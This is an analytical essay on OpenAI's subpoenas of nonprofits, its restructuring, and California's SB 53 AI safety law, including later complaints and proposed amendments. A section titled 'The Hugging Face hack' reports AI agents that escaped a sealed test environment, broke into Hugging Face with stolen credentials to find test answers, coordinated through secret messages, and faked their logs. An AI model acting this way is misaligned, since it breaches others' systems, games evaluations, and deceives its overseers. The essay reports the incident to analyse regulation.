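The restructuring best explains OpenAI's choice of targets. The company may well have suspected that Musk was behind the opposition, since its lawyers had hinted as much to Bonta in May. But Bonta and his Delaware counterpart were still deciding whether to allow the restructuring, and full answers to the subpoenas would also have shown OpenAI what its opponents were planning and whom they were talking to. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, called her group's subpoena "clearly a fishing expedition"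 into its strategy. The SB 53 request may have been an extra demand on a group that was fighting OpenAI over both the restructuring and the bill.

None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never seen a company behave like this in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon could have given that explanation and apologised, but he defended the subpoenas.

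Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas. Writing in a personal capacity, and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get the company and took no position on SB 53. But he argued that OpenAI would lose public trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy", and wrote, "We can't be doing things that make us into a frightening power." He recalled an earlier crisis over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. OpenAI had corrected the problem after one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke out.

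### What the court did and what OpenAI learned

In late August, OpenAI asked the court to make Meta hand over documents about the takeover bid. Musk's lawyers objected that he and xAI had already supplied theirs and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to that phase of the case (Malay Mail, 2025). A judge who had earlier allowed discovery about the bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". On 29 August, a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial matters in federal court, ruled that further discovery about the bid and any role Meta had in it must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

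Calvin later wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. thezvi went further, telling Kwon in a passage about Encode that the judge had admonished the company for how far its inquiries went. However, the reported remark and ruling concerned the takeover bid. They weakened OpenAI's case for requests about the bid and Meta but did not decide whether Encode had to hand over its funding records or its messages about SB 53.

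That question seems never to have reached a judge. Under federal rules, someone outside a lawsuit can object in writing to a subpoena for documents, and the party that sent it must then ask a court to enforce it. Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied, but Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers. Kwon also said Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests. By 10 October, discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Johnston also did not give OpenAI everything it wanted, though it is unclear from Field's article whether he gave it anything.

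The subpoenas still burdened the nonprofits that received them. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

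OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that Musk funded Encode, the Midas Project or the wider campaign against its restructuring. Encode and the Midas Project both deny taking his money, and Kwon wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI was "still" curious about Encode's backers. In April 2026, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to stop the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The following month, the judge dismissed Musk's claims after a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported, so the verdict did not settle who had paid for the campaign.

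## Has SB 53 constrained AI companies since it was signed?

Musk's defeat left OpenAI's restructuring in place. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed it, with conditions, on 28 October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53. In an Obsolete post that day, Lovely argued that their decision was ultimately political. Legal experts had told him all year that OpenAI should have to prove that the change would advance its charitable mission. But both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI had made up to $1.5 trillion in deals within a year and had "an army of lobbyists with deep ties to California politics". Lovely added that executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave the state if it didn't get its way.

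This shows that OpenAI could put pressure on Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, but not that he gave in to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had assured Bonta two weeks earlier that the company would not threaten to leave if sued, but Bonta could still have learned from the Journal that it might leave. Lovely also thought that OpenAI's collapse might crash the stock market, which could worry an elected official even without lobbying.

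The regulators won some concessions. On safety and security, the new company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, can halt the release of a model. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors, but at the time the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter, so most of the nonprofit's directors would be supervising themselves. The deal also removed the cap on investors' profits, and in exchange the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion. Lovely judged the deal a relative win on governance but an enormous loss on the profit caps, which would have sent most of the money to the nonprofit if OpenAI had become as successful as it hoped.

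Lovely made this argument about OpenAI's restructuring, not SB 53. SB 53 leaves Attorney General Rob Bonta less to negotiate because the legislature has already set the companies' duties. But only the attorney general can seek fines under the law, so political caution could still lead him not to pursue violations.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

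Altman had said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model.

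Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on the model lacking that autonomy. The company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Encode's Nathan Calvin also rejected OpenAI's account of the wording, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

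OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. The Midas Project's Tyler Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But the framework's ambiguity also protects OpenAI, because Bonta would have to show that the company broke its commitments. That is harder to show when the commitments are vague, so every large developer has a reason to write its framework vaguely.

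Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta does not appear to have announced any action over the release since then, or any fine under SB 53. Nolan said the penalties could run into the millions, which would require several violations even at the maximum fine. Bonta's silence is consistent with Lovely's view of him as a politician, but a weak case or an unfinished investigation would explain it just as well.

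Because of SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. A year earlier, it could only have accused the company of breaking a voluntary promise, as Lovely accused Anthropic of doing in May 2025.

### The Hugging Face hack

A more serious test of the law came that summer, when OpenAI was measuring how well its unreleased models could hack. The environment was meant to be sealed off from the internet, but AI agents, models that act on their own to reach a goal, exploited a software flaw to get online. According to KQED, they reasoned that the answers to the hacking test might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke in partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized its models were responsible.

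The agents had been leaving each other secret messages. About 1,200 found the message board and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported, citing an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

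Snow's answer largely follows from the wording of the law. The September 2025 amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded at the time. The rule on deceptive models still applies without harm, and it might cover the faked logs, since OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception. But the state may have decided that the faked logs did not raise the risk of catastrophe enough. Snow's reading is defensible, though not obvious from the text.

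Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That isn't certain either, because SB 1047 required reports only of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill's annual independent audits would have made a clearer difference. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. They agreed to study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

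Lovely's argument about politics also fits this episode, but if industry pressure helped OpenAI, it did so when legislators narrowed the bill in 2025, not by making Bonta reluctant to enforce it. He has opened an investigation into the hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, notes that the restructuring agreement required security commitments from OpenAI. Conditions that Lovely had called modest may therefore give Bonta more power over the company than SB 53 does.

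Officials elsewhere acted without any such agreement. On 3 August, 15 states led by Iowa demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena three weeks later.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

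*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 9 September 2026) described another measure that OpenAI had "advocated in California". If a model broke through another organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. This would have applied to Hugging Face, which had to discover the attack for itself. The measure would require notice to the victim rather than a report to the state, and Lehane placed wider incident reporting at the federal level.

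The request was a change of position for OpenAI. In 2025, the company had proposed that California accept its European or federal commitments in place of state rules. On 15 July, Lehane's (2026) *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which did not mention the hack, still warned states against "policy creep" and highly technical reviews. His September statement lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's account of this "a little funny", but he welcomed the proposal because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release.

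Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, saw a possible commercial motive for OpenAI's request. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that expensive monitoring could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same point to Newsom in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The objection would be strong if the new duties applied to everyone, but much weaker if they applied only to large developers, as SB 53's heavier duties do.

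OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed. In September, Newsom signed two related bills, neither of which requires AI developers to be audited. OpenAI had endorsed both only after the legislature passed them. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a system of state-approved organisations that can audit AI companies, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

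On 18 September, Newsom went further in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which mentions AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. He told state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, wider incident reporting and a kill switch. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and Moses was still waiting for the state to publish them then. New duties for developers would probably need another bill, and one passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

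### Leading the Future

AI companies and their executives are also spending money to influence who writes the next laws. In August 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

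By July 2026 the pro-AI super PAC had given $10 million to each of two other committees and still had $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and is tied to three super PACs.

OpenAI says it has nothing to do with Leading the Future. In June it said that Brockman and his wife had donated in a personal capacity, that it did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. In an Obsolete post on 10 September, Lovely argued that hardly anyone except OpenAI's employees believed this. The Brockmans had given $25 million, about a third of what the group had raised, according to The Tech Oversight Project. Lovely also cited a Wired report that Lehane had "helped set up" the group. Lehane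 told the magazine that he was not involved in the group's daily decisions and had given it no feedback since its launch.

Some of Lovely's other evidence is more disputed. The head of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text to a journalist. OpenAI denied this and did not answer Lovely's own questions.

Lovely concluded that OpenAI's leaders want "to kill regulations using any means necessary", and that they use outside groups so that their own staff won't feel responsible. He makes a good case that two senior executives helped create the super PAC and could probably influence it, but he does not show that OpenAI runs it. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the company's endorsement of four California bills the day before.

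The campaign against Alex Bores also makes OpenAI's position awkward. Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, wrote the RAISE Act, which Lehane lists among the laws OpenAI has supported. Leading the Future, a group that OpenAI's president funds, attacked him anyway. Either OpenAI has little control over the group, or its support for such laws is weaker than Lehane suggests. Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had backfired. Nothing links the group's spending to how California has enforced SB 53.

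### Federal law

Federal action has not displaced SB 53. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI rules, but in September the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. OpenAI wants Congress to pass one that builds on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, treated SB 53 as a working law that New York and Illinois had imitated. It also urged California to make sure companies tell the government enough about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's authors, helped lead Newsom's working group and now works at Anthropic.

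The remaining federal threat to SB 53 is litigation. Moses lists California's laws among the targets of a Justice Department task force on AI litigation, but no court appears to have blocked the law.
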